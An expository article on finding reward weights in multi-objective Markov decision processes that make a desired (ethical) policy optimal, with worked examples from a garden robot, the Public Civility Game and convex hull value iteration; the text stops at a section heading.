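# Choosing reward weights over several objectives in Markov decision processes so that a desired policy is optimal

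## How weights on objectives decide which policy is optimal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events, such as plus ten for delivering a parcel and minus one for each minute on the way. Many tasks have more than one objective. A delivery robot in a public garden, for example, should be quick and keep off the flower beds. Its designer can write one reward for speed and another for avoiding the flower beds, multiply each by a weight and add the results. The weights determine what the robot learns to do. If the weight on avoiding the flower beds is too small, the robot learns to drive across them.

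Much of the literature starts from the weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a mine where each mineral is an objective and its market price is its weight, so the owner can work out the best plan once the prices are known. In the problem considered here, the designer instead starts from the behaviour the agent should end up with and has to find weights that make it optimal. One reason to start from the behaviour is that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and colleagues point out can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

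### States, policies and value

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states (the robot's possible positions, for instance) and a finite set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of each possible next state and a reward for the step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

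A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is deterministic if it never randomises. Comparing policies requires a single number for each, but a plain sum of rewards could be infinite if the agent acts forever. The usual solution is discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later.

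The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. With a single reward function, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and chooses actions based only on the current state. Most of the algorithms rely on this classical theorem. Value also depends on where the agent starts, so *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes policies that are optimal for one distribution of starting states from policies that are optimal for all of them. The examples below assume one starting state.

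### From several rewards to one

In a multi-objective MDP, each step yields a list of rewards, one for each objective. A policy's value vector contains the expected discounted sum of rewards for each objective. Suppose the robot drives along the edge of a flower bed in its first step and delivers the parcel in its second. The first step earns −1 for the task, because time has passed, and −2 for the norm, because the robot has crushed some flowers. The second earns 10 for the task and 0 for the norm. With γ = 0.9, the task value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the norm value is −2, so the value vector is (8, −2).

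Now let the designer choose the weight vector (1, 3), which counts the norm three times as heavily as the task. Applied to the value vector, it gives 8 + 3 × (−2) = 2. The designer could also have weighted the rewards step by step, before anything was summed. The first step then earns −1 + 3 × (−2) = −7 and the second earns 10, which makes −7 + 0.9 × 10 = 2. The two routes always agree:

w · V = w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[(w · r₁) + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …]

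Here w is the weight vector, V is the value vector, r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors of successive steps, E is the average over random outcomes, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors' entries for each objective and adding the results. The proof uses only the fact that a constant factor can be moved outside an average or a sum.

The right-hand side is the value of an ordinary MDP whose only reward is the weighted sum, called the scalarised reward. Once the designer has fixed the weights, any standard algorithm for a single reward can solve this MDP, and the theorem about deterministic policies applies again.

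Most other ways of merging objectives lack this property. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a rule that penalizes a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here (3, 3), plus a tiny multiple of the summed shortfalls. A policy that earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), with no discounting, reaches the ideal point in total and scores 0. Scoring each step by the same rule and adding the scores gives −3.03. No simple reward per step reproduces such a rule, which is why work on choosing weights almost always uses weighted sums.

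### Three ways to compare value vectors

Suppose five policies are possible in the garden, with the value vectors below. The numbers are invented. The task has weight 1 and the norm has weight w.

| Policy | Task | Norm | Weighted value | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the beds | 10 | −8 | 10 − 8w | w ≤ 1/3 |
| Along the edge | 8 | −2 | 8 − 2w | 1/3 ≤ w ≤ 2 |
| Over one corner | 5 | −1 | 5 − w | never |
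| Detour | 4 | 0 | 4 | w ≥ 2 |
| Slow detour | 3 | 0 | 3 | never |

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The slow detour is not Pareto-optimal, because the detour has the same norm value, 0, and a higher task value, 4 against 3. The other four policies are Pareto-optimal, since each can gain on one objective only by losing on the other. When all weights are positive, an optimal policy is always Pareto-optimal, because any policy that improved on it in one objective without losing in another would have a higher weighted sum. Grand-Clément shows that an optimal policy may not be Pareto-optimal when a weight is zero. With weights (0, 1), the detour and the slow detour tie at 0, so an agent might choose the slow detour.

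The convex hull is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one weight vector, though the term has a wider meaning in geometry. In the garden, with positive weights, it consists of the route across the beds, the route along the edge and the detour. The partial convex hull contains only the policies that are optimal for at least one weight vector the designer allows, for example one with positive weights and the task's weight at 1.

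The corner route is Pareto-optimal but not on the hull. It beats the edge route only when w is above 3 and the detour only when w is below 1, so no weight makes it optimal. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that, in general, a sweep over weights can recover only policies on the hull. A later section discusses the policies that such a sweep misses.

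A lexicographic order ranks the objectives, and a lower objective counts only among policies that tie on every higher one. With the norm above the task, the detour and the slow detour come first because both have a norm value of 0, and the detour ranks ahead of the slow detour because its task value is higher. The corner route, the edge route and the route across the beds follow in that order, despite their higher task values.

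In a weighted sum, by contrast, enough task value can always outweigh a violation. A large weight can still make the top-ranked policy optimal among those available in a given MDP. With w = 3, the detour is optimal in the garden, scoring 4 against 2 for the edge route and 2 for the corner. If the parcel were worth more, so that the edge route had the value vector (11, −2) and the others were unchanged, the same weight would make the edge route optimal, with a score of 5. A weight that is right for one environment can therefore be wrong for another, even when the designer's ranking of objectives is the same.

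### The threshold between two policies

Call the policy that the designer wants the target policy, and take any rival. Write T\* and N\* for the target's values on the task and on the other objective, and T and N for the rival's. With weights (1, w) the target wins when

T\* + wN\* > T + wN

Moving the terms with w to one side gives w(N\* − N) > T − T\*. If the target does better than the rival on the second objective, N\* − N is positive and one can divide by it:

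w > (T − T\*) / (N\* − N)

The numerator is the rival's advantage on the task, and the denominator is the target's advantage on the other objective. With the detour as target, the route across the beds gives (10 − 4)/(0 + 8) = 0.75, the edge route gives (8 − 4)/(0 + 2) = 2 and the corner route gives (5 − 4)/(0 + 1) = 1. The slow detour has the same norm value as the target and a lower task value, so its total is lower at every w. The weight w must therefore exceed 2, the largest of the three ratios.

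The edge route sets that number because it does little damage and saves a lot of time. A weight of only 0.75 is enough to rule out the most destructive policy, which flattens everything in its way, but ruling out the edge route takes more than twice as much. A designer who raises the penalty only until the flagrant violations stop may well stop too early.

If the target does worse than the rival on the second objective, dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so the same ratio becomes an upper limit on w. When the edge route is the target, beating the route across the beds requires w > 1/3, beating the corner route requires w < 3, and beating the detour requires w < 2. Any weight strictly between 1/3 and 2 therefore makes the edge route optimal. When the corner route is the target, the limits contradict each other, as shown above.

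When the target has the best attainable value on the second objective, the weight has no upper limit, so a large enough weight always exists; the section on the Public Civility Game gives the proof. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same ratio in its existence proof for lexicographic orders. The proof takes the ratio's maximum over all states and all rivals that fall short on the higher objective, then adds a small positive amount.

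Computing the formula directly requires listing every rival policy. An MDP with 20 states and four actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, over a trillion, which is too many to list. Only the policies on the convex hull matter, and convex hull value iteration, covered in its own section, finds them without listing every policy.

### Three strengths of the problem

"Find weights that make the target optimal" can mean three things, and they call for different inequalities.

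The weakest version of the problem requires only that the target policy be one of the optimal policies. In the garden example, w = 2 is enough, but the detour and the edge route then both score 4, so an agent trained on the scalarised reward may learn either.

A stronger form of the problem requires every optimal policy to be a target policy, which makes the inequality strict. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) calls this problem ethical embedding. It turns a multi-objective MDP into a single-reward MDP whose optimal policies are all ethical by the designer's definition. In the paper's example, a small game about litter, the civic policy ties with a less civic one when the ethical weight is 0.7 and is the only optimal policy at higher weights. The target here has to be a group of policies,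 because policies with the same value vector tie under every weight vector.

The most demanding form also requires the weights to be as small as possible. Combined with the strict inequality, this requirement has no solution. In the garden example, weights of 2.1, 2.01 and 2.001 all work, but 2 does not. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the ethical embedding with the minimum weight that still guarantees the ethical outcome, but strictly speaking no such minimum exists.

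A margin solves this problem by requiring the target to beat every rival by a small positive amount ε. The size of the lead depends on where ε is added. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) add it to the weight, raising it from 0.7 to 0.71. The linear programme in Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) instead requires the target's weighted value to be at least the rival's plus ε. For the detour and the edge route, ε = 0.1 on the weight gives w = 2.1 and a lead of 0.2, whereas ε = 0.1 on the value gives w = 2.05 and a lead of 0.1. From here on, "margin" means the required lead in weighted value.

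### What "small" means

Doubling every weight doubles every policy's weighted value without changing the policies' order. Only the ratios between weights matter: (1, 2.1), (10, 21) and roughly (0.32, 0.68) all make the detour optimal. Asking for small weights is therefore meaningless without a convention for their scale, because a designer could divide both by a million without changing which policy is optimal. A fixed margin ε would limit how small the weights could get, but their scale would then reflect only the arbitrary size of ε. Roijers and colleagues make the weights sum to 1. Work on ethical embedding instead fixes the task's weight at 1, which leaves the agent's original reward unchanged and expresses every other weight relative to the task's.

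The scale of the rewards matters in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) gives the agent a fixed penalty for each norm violation and proves that changing the penalty's size only multiplies every policy's norm value by a constant. A penalty of 1 with weight 6 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 3 with weight 2. Neufeld then sets the penalty to −1 for the rest of the paper. Saying that a norm "needs a weight of 2" is informative only if the sizes of the penalty and the task reward are known.

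With two objectives and the task's weight fixed at 1, the designer can look for the smallest value of the other weight that makes the target policy optimal. With three or more objectives, lowering one weight may require raising another, so she has to choose what to minimise, such as the sum of the weights or the total reward an agent receives by following the target policy.

An example from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) shows that very different weights can make the same policy optimal. It has one state and four actions, with reward vectors (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2). The third objective has the highest priority, followed by the first and then the second. The third action is the target because it ties with the second action for the highest reward on the third objective, at 8, and has the higher reward of the two on the first objective, 4 against 1. The weights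 (10, 1, 100) make it optimal, with a weighted sum of 843 against 808 for the next-best action. The smaller weights (3, 1, 4) also make it optimal, with 47 against 33. Simple arithmetic shows that equal weights (1, 1, 1) work too, with 15 against 10.

Even the weights (0.1, 1, 0.2) make the desired policy optimal, by 5.0 to 4.3, although the designer's highest-ranked objective now has a fifth of the weight of her lowest-ranked one. The smallest sufficient weights depend on which alternatives are available in the environment, so they are a poor guide to how much the designer cares about each objective.

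In that example, both measures rank the four weight vectors in the same order because the target policy earns a positive amount on every objective. The rankings differ when the target earns nothing on one objective. The detour in the garden never incurs a penalty, so it earns a reward of 4 whether w is 2.1 or 2,000, and minimising that reward does not limit w.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) minimise the reward that the target policy receives. In their main case, an autonomous car, the target has the value vector (6, 0, 0) and the task's weight is 1, so here too the reward is the same, 6, for any weights on the other two objectives. If even the best policy cannot avoid some penalty, raising the weight on that penalty lowers the reward, so a programme that minimises reward raises the weight without limit. Minimising the sum of the weights avoids both problems.

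The appropriate measure depends on why the designer wants small weights. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) assume that incentives cost the designer something. If she actually pays the agent for good conduct, the payout is the natural quantity to minimise. If she wants to keep the penalties themselves small, the sum of the weights is a more suitable measure.

Very large penalties can distort learning. An agent that learns from experience only estimates the values, and a large weight magnifies the error in its estimate of the norm value. At w = 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the norm value shifts the weighted value by 10, which is more than the gap in task value between any two routes in the garden. This argument rests on arithmetic, and how much the effect matters in practice will depend on the algorithm.

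However, very small weights make the desired policy harder to learn. At w = 2.05, the detour's value exceeds the edge route's by only 0.1, so the agent must estimate both values accurately enough to detect the difference. The guarantee in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* likewise holds only once the agent's policy approximates the optimal one well enough. A designer with an imprecise learner may therefore prefer a larger margin, even though it requires larger weights.

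## One ethical weight in the Public Civility Game

In the Public Civility Game, two agents start side by side on a small grid, and each must reach its own destination. A piece of garbage blocks the agent on the left. That agent can throw the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or push it to a bin, which takes longer. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) compute an ethical weight under which the left agent's optimal policy is to take the garbage to the bin. Their method applies to any finite MDP with one moral value, here civility, once the designer has expressed that value as rewards.

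Only the left agent learns. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe the set-up in more detail in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the same work. A state consists of the positions of the two agents and the garbage. The left agent has six actions, since it can move forward, left or right, or push the garbage in any of those directions. The right agent always walks forward, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still in the first step.

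### Three rewards and two definitions

The left agent receives three rewards:

- The task reward R₀ is 20 when the agent is at its destination and −1 otherwise.
- The normative reward R_N is −10 when the agent throws the garbage at the other agent and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluative reward R_E is 10 when the agent pushes the garbage into the bin and 0 otherwise.

In general, the normative reward is never positive and the evaluative reward is never negative. This split follows a distinction in moral philosophy between what duty requires and what is good but not required. Hitting a passer-by with garbage breaks a norm, while clearing away litter earns praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues separate the two rewards to keep an agent from accumulating praise while ignoring norms.

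They call a policy ethical if it reaches the best attainable value on both moral rewards:

V_N(π\*) = max V_N(π) and V_E(π\*) = max V_E(π), with each maximum taken over all policies π.

A policy is ethical-optimal if it has the highest task value of all ethical policies. In the game, an agent following such a policy hits nobody, takes the garbage to the bin and then reaches the destination as fast as it can. These policies are the target policies, and they all have the same value vector because the definitions fix all three of its entries.

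Under this demanding standard, a policy that breaks no norm but forgoes some praise counts as unethical, just like one that injures somebody. A later journal article concedes that the definition may seem too restrictive, but defends it as necessary for its guarantees.

### The condition that an ethical policy exists

The method assumes that at least one policy is ethical, which the paper links to the maxim that "ought implies can". An ethical policy must attain both maxima. In a finite MDP, each maximum can always be attained separately, but sometimes no single policy attains both.

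Suppose an agent can earn praise only by breaking a norm. One policy has a normative value of 0 and an evaluative value of 0, and another has −2 and 5. Neither is best on both, so no ethical policy exists. If the designer gives both moral rewards the same large weight, the agent chooses the second policy, because its moral values sum to 3 and the first policy's sum to 0. The agent then breaks the norm to earn praise, which the separate rewards were meant to prevent. Separating the rewards doesn't prevent this by itself when they share a weight, so the designer has to check that an ethical policy exists.

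Neufeld restates the existence result for a case with a single ethical reward, given for complying with norms. This case is simpler because there is no second ethical reward that could conflict with the first.

### Why a large enough weight exists

The two moral rewards share one ethical weight, w. If an ethical policy exists, the existence theorem guarantees that there is a w > 0 for which every optimal policy under the weights (1, w, w) is ethical-optimal.

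Any unethical policy that is optimal at the current weight has a lower moral total V_N + V_E in some state than an ethical policy. Raising w increases the ethical policy's moral advantage in that state without limit, but doesn't change any task advantage the unethical policy has. Above some weight, the unethical policy therefore has a lower weighted value there than the ethical policy.

The second step chooses one weight that rules out every unethical policy. Each unethical policy has a weight above which it is not optimal, and the designer picks a weight above the largest of these. Some policy must be optimal, so every optimal policy is then ethical. Ethical policies have equal moral totals, so the optimal ones are those with the highest task value, which are the ethical-optimal policies.

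The workshop version states explicitly that the second step needs a finite number of deterministic policies. With infinitely many, there might be no largest value among the weights needed to beat each rival. For example, suppose that for every positive integer n, rival n beats the target by 1/n on the task and falls short by 1/n² on the moral total. Rival n then loses only when w exceeds n, so every weight is too small for some rival. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, because finitely many states and actions allow only finitely many deterministic policies.

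Allowing randomised policies does not raise the required weight, even though there are infinitely many of them. From a given starting state, the value vector of a randomised policy is an average of the value vectors of deterministic policies. If every unethical deterministic policy scores below the target, so does any average that includes one of them.

### The thresholds, recomputed

To find the weight, the designer computes the partial convex hull for weights of the form (1, w, w), using the algorithm described in the next section. She then picks the policy with the highest moral total and looks for a w that gives this policy a higher weighted total than the others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) find three policies on the partial hull for the game.

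| Policy | Task | Norm | Praise | Weighted value | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 4.67 − 10w | w ≤ 0.24 |
| Regimented | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.24 ≤ w ≤ 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w | w ≥ 0.7 |

The Unethical policy throws the garbage away without regard for the other agent. The Regimented policy avoids hitting the other agent but does not take the garbage to the bin. The Ethical policy also avoids hitting the other agent, and it takes the garbage to the bin.

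The task values fit a discount factor of 0.7 and arrival on the fourth, fifth and sixth steps respectively. The workshop version reports the same discount factor for its learning experiment. For the Unethical policy, arrival on the fourth step gives −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 20 × 0.343 = 4.67. The praise value of 2.4 is 10 × 0.7⁴, so the garbage lands in the bin on the fifth step.

The ratio from the previous section, with the moral total as the second objective, gives the thresholds:

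- Regimented beats Unethical when w > (4.67 − 2.27)/(0 + 10) = 0.24.
- Ethical beats Unethical when w > (4.67 − 0.59)/(2.4 + 10) ≈ 0.33.
- Ethical beats Regimented when w > (2.27 − 0.59)/(2.4 − 0) = 0.7.

The Ethical policy must beat both rivals, so w has to exceed 0.7. As in the garden, the milder rival sets the weight.

The figure of 0.7 is exact. On the fifth step, the Regimented policy collects 20 for arriving. The Ethical policy loses 1 for taking another step and arrives one step later, when the 20 is discounted to 14. Without the praise, the detour therefore lowers the return by 7, measured from the fifth step. The praise earned on that step is 10, so the agent gains from the detour only if the designer gives the praise a weight above 7/10.

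At w = 0.7, the Ethical and Regimented policies tie at 2.27, while the Unethical policy scores −2.33. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues break the tie by choosing a weight of 0.71, at which the Ethical policy scores 2.294 and the Regimented policy 2.27. They keep the weight this small so that the weighted environment interferes as little as possible with the agent's learning.

The 2021 paper states the required inequality for every state, which is too strong if taken literally. Once the garbage is in the bin and the destination is one step away, policies that differed earlier can finish the same way and have equal values. The calculation for the game uses only the initial state, and the workshop version counts one inequality for each possible initial state.

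The workshop version also has different values for the two rivals. Its Unethical policy has a normative value of −5, and its Regimented policy has a task value of 1.43 and a praise value of 1.2. These values move the lower threshold to 0.52. The upper threshold stays at 0.7 because (1.43, 1.2) lies exactly halfway between (2.27, 0) and (0.59, 2.4), so all three score the same at w = 0.7.

A policy that hits the other agent half the time would produce the value of −5. Averages hide differences between episodes, and *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* makes the general point that average returns cannot distinguish an objective for each episode from an objective for the average. A normative value of 0 is an exception because penalties are never positive, so they can average 0 only if the agent never breaks the norm. The Ethical policy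 therefore follows the norm in every run of the game.

### What the agent learned

An agent still has to find the optimal policy that the theorem describes. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained the left agent on the scalarised reward with w = 0.71, using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. The agent learned to take the garbage to the bin on its way to the destination.

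In the workshop version, training ran for 5,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.8, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the estimates. The agent's values settled at 0.59 for the task and 2.4 for the moral total in fewer than 1,500 episodes. These are the Ethical policy's values in the table.

The result confirms that an ordinary learner can detect a lead of 0.024, about 1% of the total value, in a game of this size. It is weak evidence about harder problems, where estimates are noisier. The paper leaves more complex environments to future work.

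### Does the norm need the same weight as the praise?

The theorem gives both moral rewards the same weight "without loss of generality". This is right as far as the existence of a solution is concerned, and it simplifies the search because the designer has to find only one number. But the published table shows that a shared weight need not be the smallest solution.

Let w_N be the weight on the norm and w_E the weight on praise. The Ethical policy beats the Regimented policy when

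0.59 + 2.4w_E > 2.27, so w_E > 0.7.

The norm weight does not appear, because neither policy breaks the norm. The Ethical policy beats the Unethical policy when

0.59 + 2.4w_E > 4.67 − 10w_N, so 10w_N + 2.4w_E > 4.08.

With w_E at 0.7, the second condition requires w_N > 0.24. The Ethical policy therefore scores higher than both alternatives when the norm weight is just above 0.24 and the praise weight is just above 0.7. With weights of 0.25 and 0.71, for example, the Ethical policy scores 2.294, the Regimented policy 2.27 and the Unethical policy 2.17. The two moral weights add up to 0.96, about a third less than the 1.42 of the published solution.

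The norm weight can be zero if the praise weight is above 1.7. The agent then avoids harming the passer-by only because using the bin earns such a large reward.

These figures cover only the three published policies. The partial hull leaves out every policy that is never optimal under a shared weight, but such a policy could be optimal when the weights differ. Suppose the game also had a policy with the value vector (2, −4, 2.4), which sometimes breaks the norm but always takes the garbage to the bin. Under a shared weight it scores 2 − 1.6w, always less than the Regimented policy's 2.27, so it would not appear in the table. With weights of 0.25 and 0.71 it scores about 2.70 and beats the Ethical policy. The published table doesn't show whether the game has such a policy. A designer who wants the smallest separate weights also has to compute the hull for separate weights.

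### From a moral value to rewards

The 2021 paper takes the moral rewards as given. The later journal article, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2022), adds a procedure for deriving them. It defines a moral value as a set of norms together with a function that scores actions. Each norm prohibits, permits or requires an action. Scores run from −1, for an action that strongly demotes the value, to 1, for one that strongly promotes it. A prohibited action must score below 0, and a required action must score 0 or higher.

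Civility in the game has one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent with garbage. Hitting scores −1 and using the bin scores 1. The conversion then works as follows:

1. In each step, the agent receives −1 for every norm it breaks, whether by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory. The sum is the normative reward.
2. The agent receives the action's score as praise if the score is positive, and 0 otherwise. This is the evaluative reward.
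3. The ethical reward is the sum of the two.

The agent is not penalized for an action that is blameworthy but permitted, because a penalty would further restrict its choices. Throwing the garbage aside is permitted as long as it hits nobody.

The article proves that any policy with the highest total ethical reward is ethical, again provided that an ethical policy exists. An ethical policy reaches both maxima, so the highest possible total is their sum, and a policy that misses either maximum falls short of it. The definition of an ethical policy is slightly stricter here than in 2021, because its normative value must be 0 rather than just the best attainable. The article also assumes that the norms do not contradict each other and sets aside genuine moral dilemmas.

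The proof shows that the rewards match the designer's list of norms and scores, but not that the list is right. If she forgets to reward the use of the bin, for instance, the Regimented policy in the table, which leaves the garbage on the ground, meets the definition of ethical-optimal. A weight just above 0.24 then solves the embedding problem, and every theorem still holds.

In the workshop version, the formula for the evaluative reward gives the agent 10 for any push after which the garbage is in a wastebasket. Read literally, this also rewards an agent that stands still and keeps pushing garbage that is already there. Endless pushing from the fifth step on would be worth 10 × 0.7⁴/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 8, compared with 2.4 for a single push. An ethical policy must have the highest evaluative value, so an ethical agent would have to push forever and never reach its destination. The published value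 of 2.4 corresponds to a single reward, so the slip is evidently in the written formula and not in the program.

Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that learned behaviour depends strongly on an accurate reward and that studies find specification errors to be frequent. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many projects add ethics as an extra reward. It recommends that researchers treat the usefulness of multi-objective and constrained methods as established and focus on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints. For the embedding method, representing ethics in the reward may therefore be harder than calculating the weight.

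### The objection from reward scale

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, observe that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all require decisions to consider several potentially conflicting factors. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) cite them for a known weakness of weighted sums, which is that even with correct rewards, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the relative scale of those rewards. This matters most where a norm must hold without exception. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never steal it, but a weighted sum favours theft if the penalty is small compared with the money saved.

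The authors accept the point, but they require the embedding to give ethical behaviour priority and prove that it does. The designer computes a weight that is large enough for the given rewards instead of guessing one. The weight still depends on the scale of the rewards, but she now knows how large it has to be.

In the journal article, the game's moral rewards are 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, which raises the threshold from 0.7 to 7, so the article uses a weight of 7.1. However, its section on learning still gives the weight as 0.71 and the learned moral value as 2.4, which are the figures for the larger rewards. With the smaller rewards and a weight of 0.71, the Unethical policy would score about 4.3 and the Ethical policy about 0.8, so the agent would learn to throw the garbage at its neighbour.

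The threshold also depends on the task reward, as it did with the more valuable parcel in the garden. If reaching the destination gave a reward of 40 instead of 20, arriving a step later would reduce the return by 12 instead of 6, and the extra step would still reduce it by 1. The detour would then lose 13 and gain praise of 10, so the threshold would rise to 1.3. An agent trained with the old weight of 0.71 would leave the garbage where it is.

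## Convex hull value iteration and the candidate policies

In the Public Civility Game, the designer found the ethical weight using a table of the three policies on the partial convex hull. She could ignore all other policies because one of these three had the highest weighted value at every weight she allowed. Convex hull value iteration is the algorithm that finds such policies. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, developed it from value iteration, a standard method for solving an MDP with one reward.

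### From single values to sets of vectors

Value iteration stores one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The algorithm updates all these numbers repeatedly until they stop changing. One such update, a backup, has the form

Q(s, a) ← E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

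With several rewards, the best action in the next state depends on the weights, which the designer has not chosen yet. Barrett and Narayanan therefore store a set of value vectors for each state and action, one for each way of continuing that is best for some weights. A pruned union of sets takes the place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) ← E[r + γ hull(⋃ Q(s′, a′))]

A backup then has five steps:

1. For each possible next state, merge the sets of all its actions.
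2. Prune the merged set by deleting every vector that is not needed at any weights.
3. Multiply the remaining vectors by γ and by the probability of that next state.
4. If there are several possible next states, form every sum that takes one vector from each state's set, and prune again.
5. Add the immediate reward vector to every vector.

*Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows with a small example that a single average vector for each action is not enough. One action leads to a state where the agent can collect either (6, 0) or (0, 6), while two other actions are worth (4, 0) and (0, 4). A program that averages the returns from the first action may store (3, 3) for it. If only the second objective counts, the program then picks the action worth (0, 4), even though the first action can yield (0, 6).

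Barrett and Narayanan prove the algorithm correct by fixing an arbitrary weight vector and following one backup. Adding a reward vector changes every weighted value by the same amount, and multiplying by γ keeps their order. The agent chooses separately in each next state, so the best sum uses the best vector from each next state's set. Pruning keeps at least one best vector for every choice of weights. The highest weighted value in each set therefore changes exactly as the state's value does in ordinary value iteration with those weights, and it converges just as fast.

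The values are only approximate when the updates stop, which matters when the chosen weight is close to a threshold. In the Public Civility Game, an error of 0.05 in one policy's task value would move the threshold of 0.7 by about 0.02. The published weight of 0.71 exceeds the threshold by only 0.01, so a designer who stopped the updates with that error could choose a weight that is too small.

### One backup by hand

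Suppose an agent in state s can take action a, which gives a reward of (1, 0), or action b, which gives a reward of (0, 0.5). Both lead to state t, where the agent chooses between rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.5, and the designer allows only positive weights.

The set at t is {(2, 0), (0, 2)}. Both vectors stay in the set because each is optimal for some weights. Discounting turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the reward for a gives (2, 0) and (1, 1), and adding the reward for b gives (1, 0.5) and (0, 1.5). With the first weight fixed at 1 and the second equal to w, the four policies compare as follows.

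| Action in s | Choice in t | Value vector | Weighted value | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | w ≤ 1 |
| a | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 + w | 1 ≤ w ≤ 2 |
| b | (0, 2) | (0, 1.5) | 1.5w | w ≥ 2 |
| b | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1 + 0.5w | never |

Pruning deletes (1, 0.5), because (1, 1) is as good on the first objective and better on the second. The hull at s is therefore (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5), and the optimal policy changes at w = 1 and w = 2.

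Ordinary value iteration gives the same answer as the hull at any single weight. At w = 1.5, the better choice in t is worth 3. Action a is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and b is worth 0.75 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.25. The hull also gives 2.5, from the vector (1, 1).

The fourth step of the backup only matters when an action has several possible outcomes. Suppose a third action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to t or to a state u, where the choices give rewards of (4, 0) or (0, 2). Multiplying each set by 0.5 for the probability and 0.5 for the discount gives (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) from t, and (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) from u. The four sums are (1.5, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The vector (0.5, 0.5) comes from choosing the first objective in t, which is best only when w is at most 1, and the second objective in u, which is best only when w is at least 2. No w meets both conditions,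 so pruning removes the vector.

Barrett and Narayanan also suggest using the stored sets in reverse to infer an agent's weights from its actions. A designer can do the same with her target policy in place of observed actions. For each state, she finds the weights at which the target's action is best, then keeps the weights that work in every state. Suppose the target takes b in s and (0, 2) in t. The choice in t requires w ≥ 1. For those weights, the best vector for b in s scores 1.5w and the best for a scores 1 + w, so w must be at least 2. Any weight above 2 makes the target the only optimal policy.

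### What pruning removes

Some of the vectors that pruning removes are Pareto-optimal among the deterministic policies, like the corner route in the garden. In Barrett and Narayanan's example, a guinea pig in a maze can reach one of four piles of food. The piles have (hay, carrot) values of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). The fourth is Pareto-optimal, but no weights make it the best.

Painter and colleagues describe convex hull value iteration with a pruning step that removes only Pareto-dominated vectors. That step would keep the fourth of the four piles. The designer would still find the right thresholds, because a candidate that is never optimal doesn't affect them, but the sets would be larger in every backup.

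*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the convex hull from a convex coverage set, which needs only one optimal policy for each weight vector and is often much smaller. Convex hull value iteration computes a coverage set. It keeps one entry for all policies with the same value vector and drops vectors that lie on a straight line between two others.

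A dropped policy cannot have a higher weighted value than the target, because its weighted value is at most an average of the weighted values of policies on the hull. But its value can be closer to the target's than theirs are, so a margin computed from the hull holds only against the policies on the hull. In the Public Civility Game at w = 0.71, the Ethical policy's weighted value exceeds the Regimented policy's by 0.024, but it exceeds that of a policy whose value vector lies halfway between the two by only 0.012.

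### Resource gathering

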